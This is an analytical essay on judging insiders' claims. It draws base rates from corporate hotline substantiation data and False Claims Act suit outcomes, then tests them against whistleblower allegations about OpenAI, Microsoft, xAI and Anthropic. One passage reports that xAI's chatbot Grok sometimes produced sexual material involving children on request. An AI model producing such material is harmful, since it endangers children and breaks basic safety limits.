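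The rates for single subjects are also unstable. Organisations substantiated 61% of accounting reports in 2024 but 46% in 2025, and the rate for product quality and safety rose from 46% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. Employees' accuracy is unlikely to have changed that much. NAVEX's mix of customers may have changed, or the way those customers classify and investigate cases, so a ten-point difference between two subjects deserves little weight.

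### Named and anonymous reports

At the median organisation, investigators substantiated 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones. The odds of substantiation were therefore about twice as high for named reports (1 to 1, compared with roughly 1 to 2). The gap has hardly changed in three years.

NAVEX's other figures give reasons to doubt that people who hide their names are more careless with the truth. Anonymous reporters wrote more often about discrimination and harassment, where substantiation rates are low for everyone, and rarely about imminent threats or data privacy, where rates are high. At the median organisation, 71% of web reports were anonymous, compared with 50% of telephone reports. If anonymity were the main problem, web reports should be substantiated less often, but organisations substantiated 39% of them and only 33% of telephone reports.

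Organisations substantiated 60% of reports that arrived by other routes, such as a conversation with a manager or an email, the highest rate of any route. Only 3% of these reports were anonymous. One likely reason for the high rate is that an investigator can go back to a known person and ask which day, which file and who else was there. Reporters can answer questions anonymously through NAVEX's system, but at the median organisation the person who made the report returned at least once for only 31% of anonymous reports.

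### Companies as judges of their own cases

All of these verdicts come from the organisations that received the reports. That is a minor problem for many subjects, such as theft by a warehouse manager, where the company is the victim and has good reason to find out what happened. But when an employee accuses the company's leaders, or claims that it punished her for speaking up, a finding in her favour may help her sue the company. The clearest case is retaliation, where only 16% of complaints were upheld. The rest may have been wrong, companies may have been reluctant to confirm them, or investigators may have been unable to prove what a manager was thinking, and the data don't show which.

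This affects how much weight an outsider should give a company's statement that it investigated a complaint of retaliation and found nothing. Suppose that half of such complaints are true, and that companies confirm 16 in every 100 and never confirm a false one. They then reject the other 84, of which 34 are true. A rejection would lower an outsider's estimate of the chance that a complaint is true only from 50% to about 40%. If companies' verdicts were always right, a rejection would mean the complaint was false. An outsider who doesn't know who investigated, or what they looked at, can't tell which of these situations is closer to the truth.

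NAVEX also has an interest, since it sells hotlines and benefits if customers believe the reports are worth having. It describes a high substantiation rate as a sign of well-informed staff and effective investigations. Its definition also raises the rate, because it counts a report as substantiated even if only part of it is correct. But NAVEX publishes the unflattering figure for retaliation and urges boards to examine it, which is some reason to think it does not select its numbers only to please customers.

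The number of reports is a poor guide to how badly a company behaves. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, but small organisations pull that figure up. In every size group from 2,500 employees upwards the median was below 1.4, so an ordinary company with 5,000 staff would get fewer than 70 a year. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed NAVEX's records for US public companies in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) and found that those with more internal reports went on to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Staff may use a hotline more when they expect someone to act on their reports. An outsider should therefore not be alarmed if an AI developer discloses 60 internal complaints in a year, or reassured if another developer of the same size discloses five.

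### From hotlines to claims about AI safety

The figures in these sources range from 0.2% to 83%. The two lowest, for SEC awards and OSHA findings, measure something too different from accuracy to serve as base rates. The hotline figures can be used with caution, because they come from cases where someone investigated what the report claimed and reached a conclusion.

For the former evaluator who says that her company cut its safety tests short, the closest hotline subject is product quality and safety, at 69%, though most of those reports probably concern ordinary products and established standards. The figure for named reports on all subjects is 50%. An outsider who knows only that a named former employee has made a specific claim about an event could reasonably start between 45% and 70%. The result in the worked example, which used invented numbers, was 71%, slightly above this range.

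That range already accounts for her having spoken, so only evidence beyond the report itself should change it. If she produces a testing schedule that would be five times as likely to exist if her claim were true as if it were false, an estimate of 50% rises to 83%.

Claims in the press differ from hotline reports in ways that can make them either more or less reliable. Journalists often look for a document or a second source before they publish, and a person who criticises a developer under her own name risks more than one who fills in a confidential form. But some claims reach the press because the company has already investigated and rejected them. These are less reliable than the average hotline report if the company was right, but may be more reliable if it rejected them to protect its managers. Newspapers also prefer dramatic accusations, whereas most hotline reports are about everyday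 matters such as rudeness, pay or a broken safety rule.

If a newspaper says it has verified an anonymous source's job, the figure for named reports may be the better guide, because the reporter can ask her more questions. Investigators often can't do that with an anonymous hotline caller. An unsigned social media post is closer to an anonymous hotline report, or less reliable than one.

The 16% substantiation rate for retaliation reports is a doubtful starting point for judging a former employee's claim that a developer dismissed her for raising safety concerns, because the accused organisations judged the reports themselves. The rate does show that she will probably find it hard to prove her case inside the company, whether or not she is right. Hotline data are even less useful for judging her claim that the culture is careless, and neither regulator nor hotline data provide a base rate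 for her forecast of disaster.

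## How False Claims Act suits turn out

Companies judge the hotline reports made against them, and most tips to the SEC never get a public answer. Suits under the False Claims Act partly avoid both problems. The act, which Congress passed during the Civil War and strengthened in 1986, is a US law against defrauding the federal government. It lets a private person, called a relator, bring a qui tam suit on the government's behalf. A relator might, for example, sue a hospital that bills a public health programme for treatment it never gave. Many relators work or have worked for the company they sue.

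### From sealed complaint to payment

The relator files her complaint with a federal court under seal, so neither the public nor the company can see it. She gives the government a copy and a written account of substantially all the important evidence she has. The Justice Department then has 60 days to investigate, but courts often extend the deadline. *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (Engstrom, 2013) examined 138 suits over defence contracts that the department decided on between 2007 and 2010, and found that the department's investigations had lasted nearly two years on average.

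After the investigation, the department can take over the suit, which is called intervening, or decline and leave the relator to continue alone. It can also settle the case or ask the court to dismiss it, even if the relator objects. A company that loses in court pays three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each false claim. The relator gets 15% to 25% of the money if the department intervened and 25% to 30% if it did not. Congress set the higher share to encourage relators to continue when officials refused to act for political reasons.

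Some rules bar suits by people who have little to add. A relator can't copy an earlier suit or sue over something the government is already pursuing in court. She generally can't rely on published information either, unless she has knowledge of her own. These rules therefore screen relators to some extent for access to inside information before anyone decides whether they are right.

False Claims Act suits go through an outside investigation, leave an official record and come to a definite end. Few other insider claims do all three, and a former employee's accusation in a newspaper may do none of them. The insider who files the suit also has to put her claim in writing before she knows what investigators will find, so she can't easily adjust it to fit the evidence.

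### How many suits produce money

Mayrell's *Digging Into FCA Stats* uses Justice Department records of suits that ended between January 2009 and June 2020. Defendants paid in about 90% of the qui tam suits in which the department intervened and about 10% of those it declined. The department intervened in about a quarter of the suits that ended in fiscal 2018 and 2019. At those rates, out of every 100 suits, defendants pay in 22 or 23 of the 25 in which the department intervenes and seven or eight of the 75 it declines, or about 30% overall.

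The proportions changed over the decade, as the table shows.

| Fiscal year in which the suits ended | Department intervened | All qui tam suits with no payment | Declined suits with no payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 20% | 76% | 91% |
| 2018 | 25% | 64% | 85% |
| First half of 2020 | 30% | 61% | 81% |

The share of suits that produced money rose from 24% to 39%. More frequent intervention explains only part of the rise. If defendants had kept paying in 90% of intervened cases and 10% of declined ones, the increase in intervention would have raised the share from 26% to 34%. Relators who continued alone also won a payment more often, in 19% of cases by 2020, up from 9%. The last row covers only half a year and 61 interventions, so chance may account for some of the difference.

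Mayrell warned that the department's records had obvious gaps and inconsistencies. The records also left out suits that were still sealed. Engstrom, whose data also left them out, counted roughly 3,000 sealed suits and thought intervention was less common among all suits than among the suits in his data. If that is also true of Mayrell's data, the real share of suits that produced money was below 30%.

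### Does the department find good cases or make them?

Critics of qui tam suits infer from these figures that most declined suits have no merit, and some judges have reasoned the same way. In one suit, the department pursued seven defendants and left out more than 400, and a federal appeals court wrote in 2011 that the claims against those left out "presumably lacked merit".

Relators' lawyers reply that intervention itself makes cases succeed. Government lawyers can ask officials at the defrauded agency to find the relevant documents, whereas a relator has to make formal requests and may not get the department's own investigation files. A company can portray a lone relator as greedy more easily than it can the government. The government can also threaten to bar the company from federal contracts, a ban many contractors would not survive. If these pressures are strong enough, companies will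 settle weak cases as well as strong ones once the department joins.

A declination can also make a suit fail. Engstrom examined a random sample of 460 suits and found that relators seemed to have dropped about 60% of the declined ones without further litigation. Some relators probably knew their evidence was poor, while others may have been unable to pay for years of litigation. Judges who treat a declination as a sign of a weak case make failure more likely still, and the failed suits then seem to confirm that the judges were right.

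Engstrom called the two explanations "merits-screening" and "merits-making", and tested them on about 4,000 suits filed between 1986 and 2011. Comparing success rates can't separate them, because the department could win 90% of its cases either by choosing strong ones or by pressuring defendants. He needed a situation where the department intervened more often for a reason unrelated to the suits' strength.

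In 1994, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that the Justice Department had an absolute right to veto a settlement between a relator and a company only if it had intervened in the case. The department had good reason to want this veto, because a relator might accept a modest payment in return for giving up all the government's claims. After the ruling, the department became about 14 percentage points more likely to intervene in that region, relative to the rest of the country.

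If the department had been taking the strongest 25 of every 100 suits and then took 14 more, the added suits would be weaker and the average recovery in its cases would fall. If it chose suits at random, the average would stay roughly the same. Engstrom compared average recoveries in intervened and declined suits, before and after the ruling, inside and outside the region. The gap between the two groups shrank by about $29 million more inside the region than outside it, as expected if the department screens suits on their merits. He considered this a minimum estimate, because taking the best suits out of the declined group should have widened the gap.

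The result is fragile, and Engstrom called it "hardly authoritative". When he used the logarithm of each recovery, which reduces the influence of very large cases, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The average recovery across all suits was about $6 million, so a few very large cases could account for much of a $29 million difference. He also tried another method to estimate how much intervention adds to a suit's value, but the results were too unstable to use. The study is some evidence that the department doesn't choose at random, but it doesn't show how much of the 90% success rate comes from choosing well.

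Engstrom found clearer evidence that the department considers more than merit. Other things being equal, it was about 7 percentage points less likely to intervene against a Fortune 100 company (one of the largest in the US) and 8 points less likely against a top defence contractor. It also intervened less when its lawyers were busier. One more open case per lawyer reduced the probability of intervention by about 11 points, but workloads typically changed by much less, enough to reduce it by only about 2 points.

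He could not measure the strength of each suit directly, so some of these differences may reflect the suits' merit. Large companies, for example, may attract weaker suits because they have more money to pay. The department was also about 9 percentage points more likely to intervene when the relator's lawyers had filed at least ten earlier suits, but experienced lawyers may take better cases.

Engstrom found no general sign that either political party intervened more. The evidence on suits connected to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan was less clear. When Barack Obama's administration decided on 11 such suits that relators had filed under George W. Bush, each had been under investigation for more than 1,000 days. The department intervened in four of them. One of the four, which had been open for more than five years, accused a contractor of forging expiry dates on food for military bases in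 Iraq. The delay may have been political, or the largest cases may take longest to investigate. Either way, an outsider who took the department's long silence to mean it had found nothing would have been wrong about those four.

### The record year of 2025

Relators filed 1,297 suits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The previous record, set a year earlier, was 980. Settlements and judgments that year in qui tam suits, most of them filed in earlier years, exceeded $5.3 billion.

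TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* points out that $2.29 billion of this money came from suits that the department had declined. Declined suits produced 43% of the money in 2025, compared with only 6% between 1986 and 2011. The coalition, which campaigns for whistleblowers, has long argued that declined suits are valuable. The 2025 figure supports this less than it first appears to, because two judgments, for about $1.6 billion and $290 million, made up more than four-fifths of the $2.29 billion, and both companies had appealed. Relators had received only about $330 million, partly because they get no share of a judgment while an appeal is pending.

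The larger judgment was against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. A jury found that its unlawful marketing of two HIV drugs had led to nearly 160,000 false claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award* (2026). The verdict suggests that a suit can have merit even if the government declines to join it, but the verdict may not stand. ArentFox Schiff's *DOJ Files Brief in Johnson & Johnson's Appeal* reports that the Justice Department criticised the trial judge's instructions to the jury about which drug uses Medicare covers. If there was no new trial, the department wanted the appeals court to set the judgment aside and have the lower court reconsider the case. The appeals court heard the case in March 2026 and later referred it to mediation. If the parties settle, there may never be a final ruling on whether the relators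 were right.

The new suits may also differ from those in Mayrell's data. TAF Coalition says the department seems to attribute the increase to "data miners", outsiders who use AI to search public records for signs of fraud. If many of their suits fail, the overall success rate will fall even if insiders are as accurate as before, so later figures will be a poor guide to insiders unless the department reports the two groups separately.

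### Why settlements and dismissals prove less than they seem to

In its announcement for 2025, the department says that, except where indicated, the claims it describes "are allegations only". A company can have good reason to settle even if it did nothing wrong. For example, it might think it has a 90% chance of winning at trial, but would owe $30 million if it lost and $2 million in legal fees either way. Its expected cost of going to trial is then $5 million, so settling for $3 million saves money. The risk of losing federal contracts is another reason to settle.

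The size of a payment therefore affects how strongly it suggests fraud. In Mayrell's data, half the payments in declined suits since 2018 were well below $500,000. A payment that small is weak evidence of fraud, because a trial could cost more. A payment of several hundred million dollars is much harder to explain as a way to avoid legal fees, although a company that depends on government contracts might still pay a great deal to keep them.

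The timing of settlements can also depend on things other than the evidence. Engstrom found that recoveries rose sharply in the last quarter of the government's fiscal year, shortly before the department announces its annual total. He thought this strongly suggested, but did not prove, that officials hurry to finish cases in time.

A dismissal is equally hard to interpret. Courts dismiss suits because another relator filed first or the information was already public. In Engstrom's data, the department itself had about 30 suits dismissed over 25 years, nearly all for such reasons or to protect classified information. A relator who describes events correctly can still lose, because she has to show that the company knowingly made a false claim for government money. She must also show that the falsehood mattered to the government's decision to pay, which a 2016 Supreme Court ruling made harder.

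One recent suit nearly ended for a reason unrelated to the relator's evidence. In 2019 a relator named Zafirov accused her employer and related companies of defrauding Medicare. They argued that the US Constitution does not allow private people to sue on the government's behalf, and in 2024 a federal judge in Florida agreed, ruling that relators act as government officers without being properly appointed. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) reports that an appeals court reversed that decision on 1 September 2026 because a relator's role lasts only as long as the case.

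The appeals court sent two other constitutional arguments back to the Florida judge, both about whether qui tam suits take away powers that belong to the president. Every federal appeals court to rule on whether these suits are constitutional has upheld them, but three Supreme Court justices have said that the question deserves attention. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that a case before another appeals court raises the same question, and that the Justice Department has joined that case to defend qui tam suits. If the challengers eventually win, courts could dismiss hundreds of suits without deciding whether the accusations were true.

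The 30% figure doesn't measure how many relators tell the truth, because it includes some companies that paid to avoid a trial and leaves out accurate accusations that failed on a legal point or for lack of money. It is lower than the 50% of named hotline reports that the median company substantiated, but a relator has to prove much more than a hotline user, and the prospect of a large reward may make it worth filing a suit that will probably fail. An outsider therefore has little reason to lower the starting estimate of 45% to 70% for a named former employee's specific claim just because most qui tam suits produce no money.

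### What to conclude when a regulator does nothing

The more often the department declines well-founded suits, the less a declination should lower an outsider's estimate of the chance that a suit is well founded. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of suits are well founded, and that the department intervenes in half of those and in 8% of the rest. It then intervenes in about 25% of all suits, as in Mayrell's data for 2018 and 2019. An intervention raises the estimate from 40% to 81%, while a declination lowers it only to 27%. If the department is more hesitant to intervene against a very large company, and does so in 30% of the well-founded suits and 5% of the others, a declination lowers the estimate only to 33%.

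The government investigates a False Claims Act suit before declining to join it, whereas busy regulators leave many complaints unexamined. Suppose a regulator acts on one in 20 sound complaints and one in 100 unsound ones. An outsider who thought a complaint had a 40% chance of being sound should lower that estimate only to 39% if the regulator doesn't act. Outsiders should therefore find out whether anyone examined the complaint before treating the lack of action as evidence, and should keep their original estimate if nobody did.

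The law also has to cover what the insider describes. The former evaluator who says that her company cut its safety tests short would have no case under the False Claims Act unless government money was involved, for example if the company lied about the tests to get paid for a model it sold to a federal agency. Officials could believe everything she said and still decline to sue, so the company would be wrong to cite their decision as proof that it tested the model properly.

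Critics can read too much into a Justice Department investigation. The department has to investigate every qui tam suit, so an investigation is no evidence that it believes the relator. A decision to intervene is better evidence, because by then the department has seen her material and chosen to put its own lawyers on the case.

Outsiders may not know that officials are looking into a claim. While a qui tam suit is under seal, sometimes for years, the relator can't discuss it publicly and the department normally says nothing. So when nothing has been announced about a company, there may be no complaint, an unread complaint, or an investigation that is close to finding fraud.

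## How insiders' criticisms of AI developers have held up

Most insiders who criticise an AI developer go to a journalist or post online, so no official has to investigate what they say. The facts have sometimes come out anyway, because somebody leaked a document, a company changed its account or former executives testified in court. Outsiders can then compare the original claim and the company's first reply with what came out later. David Robinson's essay of October 2026 is still too recent to check this way.

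### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. According to Piper, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, even admitting that the agreement existed would break it.

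Piper had read the agreement, and departing employees had received it from the company, so they all had direct access to its terms. The employees had a financial interest in keeping quiet. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that he had signed to avoid losing his vested equity, Fortune (2024) reported. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. In a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald, he said that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he was prepared to lose all of it.

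OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He conceded that its exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but wrote that he "did not know this was happening". Vox then published leaked documents. According to Gizmodo, Altman and two other executives reportedly signed papers that let the company take equity back, and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap reportedly signed the non-disclosure agreement. Quartz wrote that the documents suggested Altman did know.

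The leak showed what was in the contracts, so nobody had to trust a former employee's memory of them, but it did not establish what Altman knew. His signature would show that he had approved a document, but chief executives sign many papers without studying each clause. Fortune's statement that he had "confirmed the validity of the claims" was too broad, since he had admitted that the provision existed but denied using it or knowing about it.

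OpenAI soon began releasing most former employees from the agreements and promised not to cancel vested equity, so Kokotajlo did not have to lose his shares. His refusal to sign is still good evidence of sincerity, because he expected to lose them when he refused.

### Microsoft's tests in India

In June 2024 Kokotajlo helped organise an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind signed it. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies responsible. They asked developers to stop using contracts that forbid criticism, to give staff an anonymous way to report risks and to "support a culture of open criticism". OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous hotline.

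The letter contained few details about what the companies had done wrong. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned readers not to expect dramatic allegations, though it acknowledged that the agreements might explain why the charges seemed thin. The only specific complaint it found in the New York Times article about the group was Kokotajlo's account of a test in India.

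According to Kokotajlo, Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and some OpenAI employees believed that it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. The companies had a joint safety board to review new models for major risks before deployment. Kokotajlo said that others had told him Microsoft went ahead without the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the tests. He acknowledged that the central point was hearsay. He also had a cause to promote, since he wanted governments to regulate the industry.

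Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied it, saying that the tests in India had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said that the company first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023 and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the release.

Outsiders had little evidence to check either account against. Fortune (2023) had reported that a user in India wrote about the chatbot on a public forum in November 2022. The post was independent evidence of a test, but it did not show which model Microsoft was testing. In February 2023 a Microsoft spokesperson had told Semafor that the company began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models". That may well be true, but it does not establish which model Microsoft was running there two years later.

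In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, summarised its findings in *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against testing GPT-4 in India, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the joint board. After the investigation appeared, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested the model there on Bing. Shaw's denial had stood for 22 months. No public evidence shows whether he knew it was false or was repeating what colleagues had told him.

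Microsoft reportedly confirmed the claim about the model, but not the claim that approval was missing. Evidence for the missing approval includes The New Yorker's account and a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, which AIWI summarises. These accounts may share sources. Hilton, who signed the Right to Warn letter with Kokotajlo, also told The New Yorker that the episode had been "kind of completely ignored". Outsiders should therefore not treat Kokotajlo, the book and the magazine as three independent sources.

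In a 2023 policy document, Microsoft had written that the joint board's processes dated from 2021 and that the companies had used them to review several models, including GPT-4. This is consistent with Kokotajlo's account if the review of GPT-4 took place in early 2023, after an unreviewed test. But Microsoft also wrote that models above certain thresholds went to review before their first release or deployment. A test on ordinary Bing users in 2022 without approval would not fit that description.

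A reader could reasonably have set the claim aside in June 2024, because the speaker had it second-hand and Microsoft had contradicted him on a point of fact. But Microsoft published none of its logs, which would have shown which model was running, so its denial did not refute the claim.

### The promise of 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI more intelligent than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mainly time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members.

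Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, interviewed half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. All of them said the team never got close to the promised 20%. They also said OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between the quarterly budget meetings. The sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs, their equity or both. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. After Leike resigned, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had thanked him and promised more safety work, but the parts of their reply that Kahn quoted did not mention computing power.

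The sources agreed about the shortage, but the promise was vague. One said that nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. The team lasted about ten months. If OpenAI had spread the 20% evenly over four years, the team would have been due only about 4% by then, so OpenAI could have been on schedule while providing far less than 20%.

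The rejected requests are better evidence against OpenAI, because a company that intended to deliver most of the computing power later would still have had some reason to grant them. Disbanding the team also ended its chance of getting the rest. OpenAI could have given the remainder to other safety researchers, but only its allocation records would show whether it did. The claim that the team was short of computing power is well supported, but whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on what the promise meant.

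The sources also disagreed about when the trouble started. Five backed Leike's account and said that the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Altman, who then returned. Another said that the team had lacked computing power from the start. The timing matters for any claim that Altman was punishing the team, but not for the claim that the team was short of computing power. The disagreement also makes it less likely that the sources had coordinated their accounts.

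### Hurried tests and small teams

Real complaints about testing time, which resemble the invented case of the former evaluator, have been hard to settle. In 2024, three people told The Washington Post (in an article republished by the Sun Journal) that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush the tests of GPT-4o. They wanted to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation. The company's leaders had set a launch date in May, and the tests reportedly took about a week. Before testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to a party to celebrate the model.

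OpenAI denied cutting corners. Anyone who received the invitation can easily check it, and staff are the best authority on whether they felt rushed, but neither the invitation nor the rush shows that the tests missed anything. The year before, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously, but the promise set no minimum number of days, so the schedule alone can't show that the company broke it.

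In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, one of whom had tested its o3 model, told the Financial Times that the company had cut the time for safety tests of its main models from months to days. They also said it sometimes tested earlier versions of models instead of the ones it released. METR, an outside organization that tests OpenAI's models, corroborated the report, according to AIWI's summary. METR would know how long it had for its own tests, but not necessarily how long OpenAI's staff had.

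The length of a test could matter because, according to the summary, testers said that some dangerous capabilities had come to light only two months into an earlier six-month test. A test of a few days would miss such capabilities, unless better tools now find them faster. The sources and OpenAI could agree on how many days the tests lasted and still disagree about whether the shorter tests were worse.

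Claims about headcount are easier to check. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do anything a person can, had fallen from about 30 to 16. He had left in April, so he could not have seen most of the decline firsthand. But the article named ten others who had left, and anyone can look up where they work. With Kokotajlo, they could account for 11 of the 14 lost. The exact figure depends on whom he counted and whether OpenAI hired replacements.

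In February 2026 The Washington Post reported that the safety organisation at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. The sources were more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and the social network X, who shared internal documents. They also said that safety staff had repeatedly warned managers that the company's image tools could produce sexual images of children.

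French police raided xAI's offices days after the article appeared. The raid shows that the authorities took concerns about the company seriously, but it does not confirm the article's claims about the safety team. Police do not raid an office because its safety team is small, and they can act on suspicions that prove wrong. The company's staff list would show how large the team was, and dated messages would show whether it gave the warnings.

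Outsiders could check one claim in an earlier story about xAI without relying on the company. In September 2025, more than 30 current and former workers, who reviewed conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok, told Business Insider that users had asked for sexual material involving children and that Grok had sometimes produced it. xAI had filed no reports in 2024 with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US body that collects them, while other companies filed 67,000 AI-related reports. The center has its own records, so it can confirm the lack of xAI reports without the company or its staff. That lack does not by itself show that xAI found illegal material that year and failed to report it.

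### Reasons for dismissal

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in June 2026. According to Dunya News' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026), he says trying to put guardrails on Grok made him a target for xAI's leaders. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* adds that his concerns included discriminatory bias. Kim knows what he told his managers, and his emails may prove it, but he can only infer why they dismissed him.

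He also stands to gain from winning the suit, and Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) notes that he now heads an AI safety think tank. Neither interest would help him invent old emails, because the court could compare them with the company's copies.

The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive at OpenAI, is even harder to interpret. OpenAI fired her in January 2026 for alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT hold adult conversations and had raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. Tech Brew drew attention to the timing, but the timing alone doesn't show whether OpenAI fired her for misconduct or used a complaint, even a real one, as a pretext. Outsiders would learn more from knowing whether the complaint came before her objections and whether OpenAI had dismissed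 others over similar complaints.

### Testimony under oath

In the spring of 2026, several former insiders gave evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused them of abandoning its charitable mission for profit. OpenAI argued that he wanted to damage a competitor of his company xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Trial testimony deserves more weight than an interview because witnesses risk prosecution if they lie and opposing lawyers can question them.

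The most specific evidence about safety came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she said Altman told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by the internal safety board. When asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no".

Murati heard Altman's statement herself, but she had to rely on the lawyers to know what they had decided. Hagey's book supports her on this point. According to AIWI's summary, Altman said that the legal department had approved the release of a model called GPT-4 Turbo, and a lawyer denied that it had. In that version Altman told the board, while Murati said he told her. He may have said it twice, or somebody may have mixed up the listeners in retelling the story. In both accounts, the lawyers had not given their approval.

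Murati now runs Thinking Machines Lab, which competes with OpenAI, so she could gain from harming OpenAI's reputation. But Nolan (2025), in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, cites an article in The Atlantic reporting that Murati told staff in 2023, before she had her own company, that she was not comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI. This makes it unlikely that she adopted her view to help her new business, though it isn't evidence about the lawyers.

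Tasha McCauley, one of the board members who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, testified about lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. When it dismissed him, the board said only that he was "not consistently candid". Her testimony gave the public more of the board's reasons, but she had her own vote to defend. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the hearing, also reported testimony from Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a team that studied the risks of AGI. She said OpenAI had shifted from research towards commercial products and dissolved her team at the end of 2024.

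According to the site, Campbell learned at the same time that OpenAI was going to disband the Superalignment team. Kahn had reported that closure in May 2024, more than six months earlier. Either Campbell misremembered the date or the reporter misunderstood her. The error hardly affects what she said about her own team, but it shows that an oath is better at discouraging lies than at preventing ordinary mistakes.

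Trial exhibits are useful for fewer purposes than their fame suggests. During Altman's brief removal, he texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." The exchange inspired countless jokes, according to Fortune (2026). It is real evidence of how she saw his position that day, but it contains nothing about whether OpenAI tested its models properly.

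Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, an expert on how charities are run. They asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. A headline about that answer could easily mislead, because he was judging the lawyers' account without knowing whether it was true.

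On the stand, Altman denied that OpenAI had tried to "steal a charity" (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The jurors had to decide on Musk's claims against the company, and the judge had warned the lawyers not to turn the case into a debate about AI safety (The Business Standard, *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*). The verdict is therefore not a finding that Murati or McCauley was wrong.

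### What colleagues believe

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the teams developing AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* reports that he had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI over three years. Neither company immediately commented.

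Coxon's sentence contains a forecast about AI and a report of what his colleagues think. Nobody can check the forecast now, but his colleagues can confirm or dispute the report. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that he and others there did worry about this. He put his own estimate at more than 10% "within the next decade".

His reply only partly supports Coxon. Coxon's deadline was about four years away, while Hubinger's period runs to 2036. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over those ten years, it would be about 4% by the end of 2030. Saying that something "could" happen is also a weak claim, since even a researcher who puts the risk at 1% believes that. Hubinger spoke for himself and an unknown number of others, not for whole teams.

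Hubinger had less reason than Coxon to justify a resignation, so his agreement is more useful. He probably risked little by agreeing, though, because Anthropic presents concern about AI risk as part of its identity. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition that July for a way to "deliberately pace" AI development. People can sign such a petition because they worry about jobs or cyberattacks, so it doesn't show how many expect extinction. An anonymous survey of a random sample of staff could measure that directly.

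Some insiders' forecasts will be easier to score than others. Kokotajlo told The New York Times in 2024 that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. The 2027 date is close, but people may disagree about whether AGI has been reached. After OpenAI introduced its Astra model in 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived". Others would apply a stricter definition. Even a clear result would be little evidence for or against a 50% forecast, since events given those odds should happen about half the time.

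Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had said that it would label the advertisements and that they would not influence the chatbot's answers, but Hitzig feared that the advertising revenue would lead it to break its own rules. Outsiders could check part of her warning within a few years, because users can see whether the advertisements are labelled and researchers can test whether advertisers get favourable answers.

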